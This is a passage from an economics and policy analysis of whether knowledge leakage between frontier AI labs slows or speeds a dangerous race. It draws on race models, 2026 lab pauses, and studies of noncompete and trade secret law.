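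The result for falling behind is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). When the player had just moved unsafely, the coefficient was positive. Adding up the regression's coefficients gives the following estimates.

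| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

The change of sign has reasonable statistical support (an interaction of 0.466, *p* = 0.011), but the figures in the last three rows are rough. They suggest that leaders who have been careful stay careful and that leaders who got ahead by taking risks keep taking them. Averaged over all four situations, leaders in the experiment showed no sign of playing more safely.

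The rules of the game explain part of this. Both players started level and moved either one step or one and a half steps each round, so a player could get ahead only by making more unsafe moves than the rival, not by having better ideas. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the results show associations and don't isolate what causes unsafe moves.

A player who lost the race also faced no setback. Someone far behind therefore had a financial reason to be careless, since unsafe moves offered a higher payoff at little risk. A trailing AI lab is in a different position because its own model could still cause a catastrophe or expose it to lawsuits. The experiment also left out harm to bystanders. Its participants were individuals recruited online who played for about ten rounds and, unlike a company, didn't have to answer to a board, regulators or customers.

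The imitation result is the better supported of the two, although it was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance. It also depended on players seeing each other's every move, and labs seldom see each other's precautions so clearly.

### Whether labs spend a lead on safety

The 2026 public debate about "pacing" (deliberately slowing AI development across companies) gives some evidence about whether labs with time to spare use it for safety.

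*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that frontier lab employees signed in July, says that society may need "the option to buy time". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

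OpenAI's pause that summer followed the Hugging Face break-in, so an accident prompted it rather than a comfortable lead. Soon afterwards the company released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the argument that followed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China wouldn't pause.

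Within nine hours on September 12, the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

The clearest case of a lab giving up time without an accident came in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race.

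If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. A loss that large fits the idea that a lab can do more safety work when its lead is longer. But Anthropic's lead over other American labs was small or uncertain, so the delay also shows that a lab will sometimes slow down without a large lead. Anthropic spent part of the six weeks protecting the weights, which also protects its lead.

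Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that delays of this size are far too short. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause now and an attempt to negotiate an international deal. If he is right, a leak that shortens the lead by three months removes only a small part of the time needed for safety, and no realistic improvement in secrecy would supply the rest.

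A leader may also use its lead to get further ahead. The incentive to do this grows as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, because a lab with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster. Three months spent on safety then set the lab back by more than three months of progress. Withholding a model from customers doesn't remove this incentive, since the lab can keep using the model for its own research. If a lab behaves like this, losing part of its lead reduces its safety effort only slightly, because it was using little of the lead for safety.

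Predicting the effect of a leak therefore requires estimating how much of each extra month of lead the leader would use for safety. If a leak removes two months of lead, a lab that would have used a quarter of that time for safety loses about two weeks of safety work. With an enmity of 0.8, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a loss of two and a half months for the same leak. The delays a lab has accepted while ahead are better evidence of where it falls in this range than its executives' support for a slowdown that would bind everyone.

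## Predicting what leakage does to the reward for racing

Leakage can shrink the reward for arriving first, which gives a lab less reason to cut corners on safety. Economists have long studied this effect in other industries, where they usually worry that leakage discourages research, but some discouragement could be welcome in a dangerous race.

### Why leakage can discourage research

Economists use *appropriability* to mean the degree to which a firm keeps the returns on its own research. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that appropriability is naturally low, because information costs much more to produce than to copy. A firm that pays the whole cost of a discovery and keeps only part of the benefit will do less research than would be best for society.

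In 1984 Michael Spence pointed out that spillovers also make progress cheaper. In his model, a firm's knowledge grows with its own research spending plus a fraction *θ* of everyone else's. Suppose three labs each need ten units of knowledge. If *θ* is 0, each lab must spend ten. If *θ* is 0.5, each gets half of the other two labs' research for free, so it needs to spend only five. So even if leakage made every lab halve its research spending, the technology could advance as fast as before.

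Spillovers are hard to measure because a rival's research both provides ideas and takes away customers. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated the two effects in 2013 by using patents to measure how close American firms were in technology and sales to measure how close they were in product markets. IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola all patented in similar fields, for example, but IBM competed mainly with Apple and Intel mainly with Motorola. Research by firms with similar technology raised a firm's productivity, while research by its competitors lowered its market value. The economists estimated that research returned about 55% to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it.

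Frontier labs have similar technology and products, so a leak between them should help the follower and hurt the leader. But these estimates measure how much of the return on its research a firm fails to capture, not how much less research it would do if it captured less.

### Why leakage can also speed up an industry

Cohen and Levinthal argued in 1989 that a firm needs research of its own to absorb what leaks from others, so more useful knowledge from outside can lead it to do more research.

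Rivalry can have a similar effect. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models an industry of two firms in which the one behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Competition keeps profits low when the firms are level, so both have a strong incentive to pull ahead. Leakage makes a level firm try less hard, because its next lead won't last, but it also brings the firms level more often, and when they are level, both push the technology forward instead of only one.

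In the simplest version, a firm that is one step ahead stops doing research. A level firm's rate of advance *x* then solves

*x*² / 2 + (*r* + *h*)*x* = Γ / *β*

Here *r* is the interest rate, *h* is the rate at which leaks alone close a gap, Γ is the extra profit from taking the lead, and *β* measures the cost of research. The table uses invented numbers: a leader earns 1 a year, a follower earns nothing, firms that are level earn a third each, *r* is 3% and *β* is 4/3.

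| Average time for leaks alone to close a gap | Advances a year by each level firm | Share of time the firms are level | Advances a year at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 0.97 | 22% | 0.44 |
| Two years | 0.60 | 41% | 0.49 |
| One year | 0.41 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Six months | 0.23 | 82% | 0.38 |
| Three months | 0.12 | 94% | 0.23 |

With leaks that take two years to close a gap, the frontier advances about 13% faster than without leaks, although each firm does much less research when it is level with its rivals. Very fast leaks nearly stop progress. Aghion and colleagues found the same rise and fall in most of the cases they solved. The exception was an industry whose products are almost interchangeable, where even a little leakage could slow progress. AI may be close to that exception. Arbel and Tokson mention the view that users increasingly switch between models based on cost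 and convenience, though they add that there are strong arguments on both sides.

Most of the evidence from real industries is about competition in general rather than leakage. In 2005 Aghion and four other economists found that patenting by British firms rose with competition up to a point and then fell. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship in American data, so this inverted U may not hold everywhere.

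### How a racing lab weighs a month of delay

Gan models a race in which a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In this model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The benefit is the *value of a month*, the amount by which a month's delay at every lab would lower the total hazard. Hazard adds up over time, and a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

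For *N* labs that are level, the calculation has three steps.

1. A month's delay postpones the lab's earnings, which costs it the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25%.
2. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* / *N*. Here *κ* measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage raises the chance of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5, the cost is 2.5%.
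3. Against this total of 2.75%, the lab counts only the hazard that its own delay removes. That is a third of what a delay at all three labs would remove.

A racing lab therefore waits only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%. Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 8.3% a month

Under a common rule, all three labs delay together. No lab's chance of winning changes, and the delay removes a full month's value, so the hurdle is just *r*, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore turns down many delays that would leave all three better off.

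| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but *κ* is half as large | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds them | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

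Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, and they depend heavily on the inputs. The number of labs, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The stretch runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that racing labs put half of it into capability research, and that they always put 5% into safety. Gan picks the *κ* that makes 50% the labs' best choice. The 8.3% hurdle is therefore the value needed to explain a race that fast, and no one has measured it in real labs.

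If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle is only 1.7% a month. The prize then accounts for less than half of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two ways of calculating that share. If the dangerous stretch lasts less than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes 50% the labs' best choice.

### What instant sharing would do

The strongest argument that leakage slows a race is Gan's Proposition 3, which shows that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all capability findings were published instantly. No lab could get ahead because all would share one frontier, so the part of the hurdle that comes from the prize would disappear.

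Sharing also changes how a lab counts the danger. In a race with separate projects, a lab gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the hazard. With a shared frontier, its research has a one-third effect on both the arrival date and the total hazard. The thirds cancel, so the hurdle is *r*, the same as under a common rule.

Real releases fall short of this, as Gan acknowledges. Publishing late or keeping research private restores part of the reward for speed. The model also leaves out foreign rivals. A foreign lab that read everything and published nothing would have the domestic labs' knowledge as well as its own, and the domestic labs might speed up in response.

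A leading lab also has little reason to publish voluntarily. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each lab wants to maximize its lead over its best rival, or minimize its lag. Publishing brings a lab improvements from outsiders, but it also helps its rivals. A lab that is far behind can gain from publishing because its work adds little to what the leaders know. For a leader, the help to rivals is more likely to outweigh the gain. Voluntary publication would therefore tend to spread the followers' findings but not the leader's. Leaks can spread the leader's findings too, though usually only in part and after a delay.

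### When leaks shorten a lead without ending it

In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^*κ*, which is about 1.08. A 12-month head start multiplies them by about 2.5 and gives a lab a 55% chance of beating two rivals that are level with each other. If leaks cut the head start to three months, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.25 and the lab's chance of winning falls to about 39%. Three level labs would each have a 33% chance, so the leaks would remove about three quarters of the head start's gain in the chance of winning. The paper doesn't model leaks that shorten a lead, so the three-month case is an illustration using Gan's *κ*. If *κ* were about 0.01, the value that fits a 25% chance of catastrophe, even a 12-month head start would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

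Partial leakage could be worse for safety than either perfect secrecy or instant sharing, because it can keep rivals close together while still rewarding whoever is slightly ahead. A leader may have enough time to be careful under perfect secrecy, and nobody gains by hurrying if knowledge is shared instantly.

As a rough test using Gan's numbers, suppose leaks halve every lead, so that *κ* is effectively halved. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 49%, as the table shows, so partial leakage is much better than secrecy. But Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed, so this result leaves out the harm from a closer race.

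That harm could be just as large. The fall from 75% to 49% roughly halves the total hazard, from 1.39 to 0.67, so the closer race would have to double the hazard to cancel the benefit. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model with an enmity of 0.8, halving the leader's gap raised the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%, which doubles the hazard. The two models measure different things, so the match is a coincidence, but it suggests that neither effect is obviously larger.

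The result also depends on how the leaks work. Halving *κ* assumes that leaks remove the same share of every lead, however short. If rivals instead learn everything three months after the leader does, a lab that gets one month ahead keeps the whole month. A lab level with its rivals therefore has as much reason to hurry as it would without leaks. The leaks remove only the reward for extending a lead beyond three months. Leaks this slow would probably do little to reduce the pressure on the leading American labs, which are in a close race.

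If a lab is nine months ahead, leaks with a three-month delay would cut its lead to three months and prevent it from growing again. If the lab had been using the extra six months for safety, that work would be at risk, and its rivals would be close enough to compete for the lead. Partial leakage is most harmful when a leader has a long lead, spends much of it on safety, and would still gain from a short one. It is more likely to help if the leader was using its lead to build stronger models, or if leaks take a share of even the shortest lead.

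### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

Labs also compete over when to release a finished model. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first and release it a period later. If a firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other firm arrives.

Suppose each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, while an unsafe one costs its maker 1 and has to be withdrawn. Releasing alone without testing therefore loses 0.04 on average in the first period, whereas waiting for a perfect test costs nothing. The advantage of going first matters only if both products are safe. The chance of that is about 36% if the two firms' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

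| Market share the first firm keeps | Expected gain from going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.07 | Both release early |
| 60% | 0.036 | Both release early or both wait |
| 55% | 0.018 | Both wait |

With a share of 60%, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A firm that releases early loses only 0.02 if its rival does the same, because they split the market and the expected loss. Fear of missing out can then lead both to release early, which leaves them worse off than if both had waited.

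Leaks that help a follower catch up reduce the first firm's advantage and so make waiting more attractive. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight models partly for this reason. But leaks of technique also make the firms' products more alike, which makes waiting less attractive. If one product is safe, the other is then more likely to be safe too, so the firms are more likely to compete for the same customers. In the example, if leaks cut the first firm's share from 70% to 60% but also make the two products equally safe or unsafe, the gain from going first is 0.048. This is more than the loss of 0.04, so both firms still release early.

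Similar products can also encourage firms to wait. If a firm's tests are poor, it may prefer to let its rival release first and see whether anything goes wrong. When the risk is high enough, both firms may wait, even though they would earn more in total if one of them released first.

The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after it first causes harm, so it fits a faulty commercial product better than a loss of control over AI. It also leaves out spending on safety beyond the test. In the model, a lab that waits gets its test results for free, but a real lab would have to decide how thoroughly to test.

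### Rewards that leaks may not reduce

Leaks can slow a race only if they reduce the reward for winning it. A lab that is first with a new capability may attract investors and use their money to buy chips, which it keeps after the technique behind the capability has leaked. It may also win government contracts or customers who find it hard to switch. Some people in AI labs and governments hope for more, such as lasting military or political power.

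Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, is the most serious case because it could turn even a short lead into a longer one. Arbel and Tokson reply that such a lead would last only if growth were exponential. They instead expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They think competitors would catch up soon after their own systems reached the same stage.

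They wrote this reply in May 2026. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, which makes the reply less reassuring. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI help with research. A few months with a better internal model may therefore be worth more than they used to be, though this isn't evidence of an unlimited feedback loop. Chip shortages don't clearly favour the followers either, since the leading labs have more chips.

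Labs may also keep racing when the prize isn't worth the danger, as firms do in the crowded races that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model.

Leaks can slow a race without removing the whole reward. In Gan's model, lowering the prize's share of the labs' stakes from a half to a quarter cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Real labs might respond much less, since the size of the drop depends on Gan's assumptions about how much risk each month of delay removes.

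The speed of a leak therefore matters as much as its extent. If rivals get a technique within weeks, the leader has little time to use it to gain investment, chips or a stronger model. If rivals need a year to get it, the leader may already have secured most of what it was racing for, so the prospect of a leak would give it little reason to slow down.

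## Testing the predictions against research on noncompete rules

A change in a state's law on noncompete agreements can make it easier or harder for engineers to take what they know to a competitor, while the firms and their technology stay the same. Economists can then compare that state with others whose law didn't change. If the fear of leaks holds research back, firms should do more research once the law makes it harder for staff to join competitors, but if leaks help an industry by spreading ideas, the same law should slow the industry.

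The United States is a good place to test these predictions because each state sets its own rules on noncompetes. California refuses to enforce them, while most other states enforce them if a court finds their length and scope reasonable. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all noncompetes in 2024, but courts blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025, according to ACC's *Employee Mobility* (2026), a briefing for company lawyers.

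### Silicon Valley and the California rule

The idea that noncompete law can shape a whole industry comes from a law professor's paper, *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999). It compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the belt of technology firms around Boston that Silicon Valley overtook. AnnaLee Saxenian had explained the difference by culture, since Californian engineers moved between firms while engineers in Boston expected to stay with one employer. Gilson argued that the law helped create the culture. Tacit knowledge spreads best when the people who have it change jobs, and Massachusetts let employers stop those people from joining a competitor.

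California's rule had nothing to do with technology. It dates from the 1870s, when the new state was assembling a legal code from Spanish, Mexican and English law. Gilson thinks this was lucky, because firms would have struggled to agree on such a rule themselves. Each firm gains by hiring its competitors' engineers and loses when they hire its own, so it would like noncompetes to bind only its own staff. Gilson also warned that copying California might not work in other regions, because the benefit of shared knowledge has to outweigh the weaker incentive to do original research, and that balance differs between industries.

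*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) tested the first link in the argument with monthly survey data on employment. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law plays some part. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. The law covers every industry, so it can't produce high mobility by itself. It may only permit mobility where employers and workers both have a lot to gain from it, as they do when a competitor has a better design and needs engineers quickly.

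### Michigan's accidental change of law

A comparison between California and other states can't separate the law's effects from those of California's other differences. Michigan offered a better test in 1985, when its legislature repealed a 1905 ban on noncompetes while reforming antitrust law, apparently without realizing it. "We backed our way into it," a Michigan lawyer told Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, 2008). More than twenty pages of legislative analysis don't mention noncompetes as a motive for the reform.

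The researchers followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, either in Michigan or in ten other states that they classed as not enforcing noncompetes. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. After the repeal, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employer, relative to inventors in the other states. The drop was larger for people with narrow skills. A programmer can find work in an unrelated industry, but for a speech-recognition scientist, as for many AI researchers, most potential employers compete with the current one.

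Two law professors who defend noncompetes, Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, found problems with this result. Michigan's mobility rate rose from 7.2% to 9.0%, while the rate in the comparison states rose from 8.0% to 10.8%. Relative to those states, Michigan's rate fell by about 8%, so more than half of the 19.8% depends on statistical adjustments, such as the one for the car industry. The repeal also left existing noncompetes void, so its effect should have grown slowly as workers signed new ones, but the published study found the strongest effect in the first few years. Barnett and Sichelman also object that most of the comparison states enforced noncompetes, but this seems less serious, because a comparison state only has to keep the same rule throughout.

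Michigan therefore provides decent evidence that noncompetes make inventors less likely to move, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It provides little evidence about innovation, because patenting in the state didn't visibly depart from its expected path until about 1995, and by then California's technology boom was distorting the comparison.

### What happened to research and patents

The fullest test of the predictions about innovation is *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023), which uses 73 changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. It scores each state from 0 to 1 on how easily employers could enforce a noncompete, based on seven legal questions. Virginia's score fell in 2002, for example, when a court ruled that an employer had to offer more than continued employment in exchange for a noncompete signed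 after the job began. Judges made 90% of the changes, usually while settling a dispute between one employer and one former worker, so local trends in research are unlikely to have caused them.

For their main estimate, the economists compared the first lasting change in each of 15 states with 11 states that never changed their law, from four years before the change to ten years after. They weighted each patent by how often later patents cited it, a rough measure of its importance. In their December 2024 revision, they found that a typical tightening of the law reduced weighted patents by 15.7% across the state, or by 18.4% when they compared patents within the same field of technology. The loss grew over the ten years after the change.

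Patents might have fallen because firms kept more inventions secret, since their staff could no longer carry the secrets away. Johnson and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they looked at makers of drugs and medical devices, which patent nearly everything because their products are easy to copy. Their patents fell too, although this estimate is less certain (*p* = 0.08). Second, they found that listed companies were only about 1% more likely to report having valuable trade secrets. Kang and Lee did find Californian firms switching between patents and secrecy after the law there loosened, so some of the change in patents may not reflect a change in invention, but it would be hard to explain all of it that way.

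The results for listed companies bear most directly on leakage and the reward for research. After a typical tightening of noncompete rules, these companies spent 10.4% more on research relative to their assets, as one would expect if they had previously feared losing their findings. Yet their citation-weighted patents fell by 31.8%. Together, these changes suggest that each dollar of research produced nearly 40% less. Protection from leaks encouraged each firm to spend, but the firms lost more by no longer learning from one another.

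### Whether less movement explains the loss

Inventors changed jobs only 3.5% less often after a typical tightening of noncompete rules, which looks too small to explain the loss of patents. About two thirds of the drop in the raw data appeared only because inventors filed fewer patents, which gave researchers fewer chances to see them move. Johnson and colleagues estimated this part by simulating inventors who changed jobs at a constant rate, then subtracted it to get the 3.5% figure.

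Across 19 fields of technology, those with a larger fall in job moves also had a larger fall in patents, at a rate of nearly one to one. At that rate, a 3.5% fall in moves would account for only about a fifth of the lost patents. New firms may account for some of the rest. They created 7% fewer jobs in innovative industries, perhaps because they couldn't hire experienced people. Employees may also put less effort into ideas they can't take elsewhere.

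Citations provide more direct evidence that knowledge spread less. Patents that cited at least one other American firm fell by about 12%, while patents that cited none fell by about 4%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is what one would expect if firms were learning less from each other. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance (*p* = 0.29), though it was clearer in the first five years (*p* = 0.07).

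A state that tightens its law might also lose inventors to its neighbours without any loss to the country. To test this, the economists compared technologies instead of states. Some technologies happened to have many of their inventors in states that later tightened the law, and patenting in those technologies fell nationwide. The economists estimated that a typical tightening in every state at once would cut patents by 23%. So the research didn't just move elsewhere, and other states probably lost ideas they would have built on.

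### Where the other studies agree

Reinmuth and Rockall (2024), in *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, studied 26 changes in the law and found a similar result for patents. They began with Ohio, whose supreme court suddenly made noncompetes much easier to enforce in March 2004. Patents and inventors' job moves both fell there relative to a weighted mix of other states. The economist Jessica Jeffers, whose results both teams describe, focused on investment and new firms.

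| After a typical tightening | Johnson and colleagues | Reinmuth and Rockall | Jeffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 16–18% fewer, weighted by citations | 13% fewer | – |
| Job moves by inventors | 3.5% fewer | 22% fewer | – |
| Research spending at listed companies | 10.4% higher | – | No effect |
| Physical investment at listed companies | No effect | – | Higher |
| New businesses | 3.1% fewer | No significant effect | Fewer |

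The agreement on patents is impressive because the teams used different samples and methods. Reinmuth and Rockall found the loss mainly at established firms, which are the ones noncompetes protect. Those firms should have done more research if a lack of protection had been holding them back. In a later summary, Reinmuth and Rockall put the overall fall at 14% within five years and the fall in young fields of technology at 32%. They also found that the productivity of listed companies fell by about 6%. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on which inventions firms chose to patent.

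Findings about the reward for research are less consistent. Jeffers found that tighter enforcement increased spending on buildings and equipment but not on research, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues found. The two studies used different law changes and measured companies' exposure to them differently. Shi found that companies whose chief executives had noncompetes spent more on research, which supports Johnson and colleagues. On balance, leakage probably discourages research spending, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that tighter rules reduce patents.

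The estimates of job moves are also far apart, and the later summary by Reinmuth and Rockall gives an even larger fall of 31%. If the true figure is closer to theirs, the drop in mobility could explain most of the lost patents. The disagreement about new businesses may come partly from what each team counted. Reinmuth and Rockall used applications to start a business, many of which may never lead to a firm with employees, while Johnson and colleagues counted workplaces that opened.

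### The case for noncompetes

Barnett and Sichelman defended noncompetes in 2020, before most of these results appeared. They first argue that a firm that teaches an engineer a valuable skill, or lets that engineer into an expensive research project, risks having a competitor hire the engineer and benefit from its investment. If the firm can't prevent this, it may train people less, restrict what they know or drop the project. A noncompete lets it invest with more confidence.

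Barnett and Sichelman also think the usual story of Silicon Valley is wrong. Californian firms could slow departures by suing over trade secrets and by making employees forfeit pay if they left. In Massachusetts, courts often narrowed noncompetes or refused to enforce them, and engineers seem to have moved between firms a good deal anyway. One study of 22 Massachusetts computer firms between 1965 and 1975 traced half of their products directly to technology from the founders' or engineers' previous employers. Barnett and Sichelman think Boston declined for a simpler reason, which is that its leading firms had bet on the minicomputer and the personal computer replaced it. Boston later recovered as a centre of biotechnology.

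They conclude only that the evidence then available couldn't justify a ban and that courts should keep judging each agreement on whether it is reasonable. They don't claim that noncompetes increase innovation everywhere. Much of that evidence was weak. Several studies sorted states crudely into those that enforced noncompetes and those that didn't, and different scales of enforcement often gave the same state different ratings.

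The newer studies answer much of this criticism. Johnson and colleagues used a graded scale that Barnett and Sichelman themselves considered somewhat better than the alternatives. They followed each state through a change in its law, so lasting differences between states, such as California's climate or Boston's universities, can't explain the result. Accounting for changes in trade secret law made almost no difference. *UNH Study Shows Non-Competes Can Stifle Innovation* (Sanborn, 2025) describes similar results from finance professor Zhaozhao He, who found that stricter enforcement lowers the value of patents even at companies that invest heavily in research.

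Some of the criticism still holds. The new studies measure what the law allows, not which workers signed a noncompete or which employers would have sued. They also can't settle the argument about Silicon Valley. Johnson and colleagues left California out of their main estimate because its patenting grew so fast in the 1990s that no other state made a fair comparison. Barnett and Sichelman were probably right that noncompetes encourage firms to invest, and right to doubt the Silicon Valley story. But across the law changes studied since, the gain in investment hasn't made up for the loss of shared knowledge.

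### From noncompete law to a race between labs

If loosening noncompete law has the opposite effect of tightening it, a typical loosening would cut firms' research spending by about 9% and raise their state's output of weighted patents by roughly a fifth. This is close to what the model by Aghion and colleagues predicts for moderate leakage. Leakage therefore does not necessarily slow a field, even when it leads every firm in the field to spend less on research.

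A small amount of leakage can make up for the research it discourages. In Spence's model of spillovers, suppose three labs each cut their research from 100 units to 91 because leaks have made it less rewarding. Each lab makes up the loss if it gains just 5% of the other two labs' research (0.05 × 182 = 9.1). With only two labs, each would need 10%. These figures assume that the labs learn different things. If they all run similar experiments, leaks save the follower some work, but the leader learns very little from them, and the frontier may not move any faster.

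These findings are a reason not to count on leakage to slow AI labs down. In Gan's model, halving the value of a small lead makes labs cut capability research by more than four fifths. Companies facing a change in noncompete law adjusted their research spending by about a tenth, if at all. The comparison is rough, because changing noncompete law is a much milder shock than halving the value of every lead. But the studies give no evidence that companies stop competing when their knowledge becomes harder to keep.

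Research spending is also a poor guide to safety effort. A lab could cut its research budget by 9% without changing which tests it skips before a release, or keep its budget and test for longer. None of the studies measured how carefully firms checked their products. Even the results for drugs and medical devices don't help, because regulators decide much of the testing there and a firm can't drop a required trial when a rival gets close. This research therefore doesn't test the argument that a smaller lead leaves less time for safety, though the citation results do support the argument's first step, that departing workers carry useful knowledge to other firms.

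Patents also may never cover an AI lab's most valuable training methods, since a patent has to describe the invention publicly. If freer movement led labs to do less of this secret work, patent counts wouldn't show it. The fall in productivity that Reinmuth and Rockall found makes this gap less worrying for ordinary companies, but their data come from long before the race to build frontier models.

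The firms in these studies also had far more sources of ideas, and far more competitors for their staff, than a frontier lab has. Many of their departing engineers went to firms that sold something else. After Michigan began to enforce noncompetes, technical workers there became more likely to switch industry and earned less when they did, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016). A researcher who leaves one leading AI lab will often join another, which hurts the old employer more than a typical firm would be hurt by a departure. Leakage could therefore discourage AI labs more than the 10% figure suggests. The much larger effect on patents in young fields suggests the opposite, since AI is a young field in which people try many approaches and benefit from knowing what failed.

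The effect of more leakage also depends on how much an industry already leaks. Reinmuth and Rockall limit their conclusion to "current levels of enforceability", which in most states let employers hold on to some of their staff. California's AI labs already can't use noncompetes, and their knowledge also gets out through distillation, publication and rumour. The noncompete studies mostly describe industries where more job-switching still helped. An industry that already leaks a great deal could be past the point where more leakage starts to slow progress, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. Evidence from Ohio or Virginia can't show whether AI is past that point.

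## Testing the predictions against trade secret law and espionage

Noncompete rules affect only the knowledge people carry to a new job. Trade secret law also covers documents and code, and espionage cases show what happens when a rival gets a lot of knowledge that its owner tried to protect.

### When a court can block a job move

Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can temporarily stop someone from taking a job if their old employer shows that they couldn't do it without using its trade secrets. The employer doesn't need a noncompete or proof that the person intends to reveal anything. In the best-known case, from 1994, William Redmond left PepsiCo, where he managed sports drinks, for a rival, Quaker. He had no noncompete, and he had promised Quaker in writing not to disclose other companies' secrets. The court still kept him out of the job for about five months, reasoning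 that he would need "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" to avoid using PepsiCo's plans. The same reasoning would apply to a researcher who designs training runs at one AI lab and moves to a similar job at another.

Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade secrets and innovation*, tested the doctrine's effect on 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003. They compared inventors in states whose courts adopted it, such as Illinois and Washington, with inventors elsewhere. Two to four years after adoption, citation-weighted patents per inventor had fallen by 4–6%. By the fifth year the estimate was no longer statistically significant. Rejecting the doctrine had no clear effect, probably because a rejection left the law as it was. State totals suggested that adoption reduced patents by about 25%, but they also suggested that rejection reduced them just as much, so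 the estimate for individual inventors is more credible.

As with noncompetes, the fall in patents could partly reflect a switch to secrecy. Contigiani and colleagues checked this by looking at industries such as chemicals, where a single patent can protect a whole product and firms have little reason to forgo it. Citations per patent fell by about 5% there, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole decline. Citations per patent didn't fall in industries such as electronics, whose products combine many inventions. AI probably resembles electronics more than chemicals in this respect.

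Contigiani and colleagues prefer a different explanation from the one that best fits the noncompete studies. They suggest that inventors who can't move to a competitor have less reason to impress one, so they put less effort into their own specialty and more into work that other industries might value. Patents in the chemicals group did become useful across a wider range of fields. Inventors changed jobs less often but combined unusual technologies as much as before, which doesn't support the idea that they were learning less from other firms. This evidence against lost learning is fairly weak, because a researcher can learn a lot from a competitor without combining unusual technologies.

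The doctrine also affects how firms finance themselves. Sandy Klasa and three other economists found in 2018 that companies increased their debt relative to unaffected rivals after their state adopted it. A firm that fears losing its secrets apparently borrows less so that it can survive if a competitor gets them.

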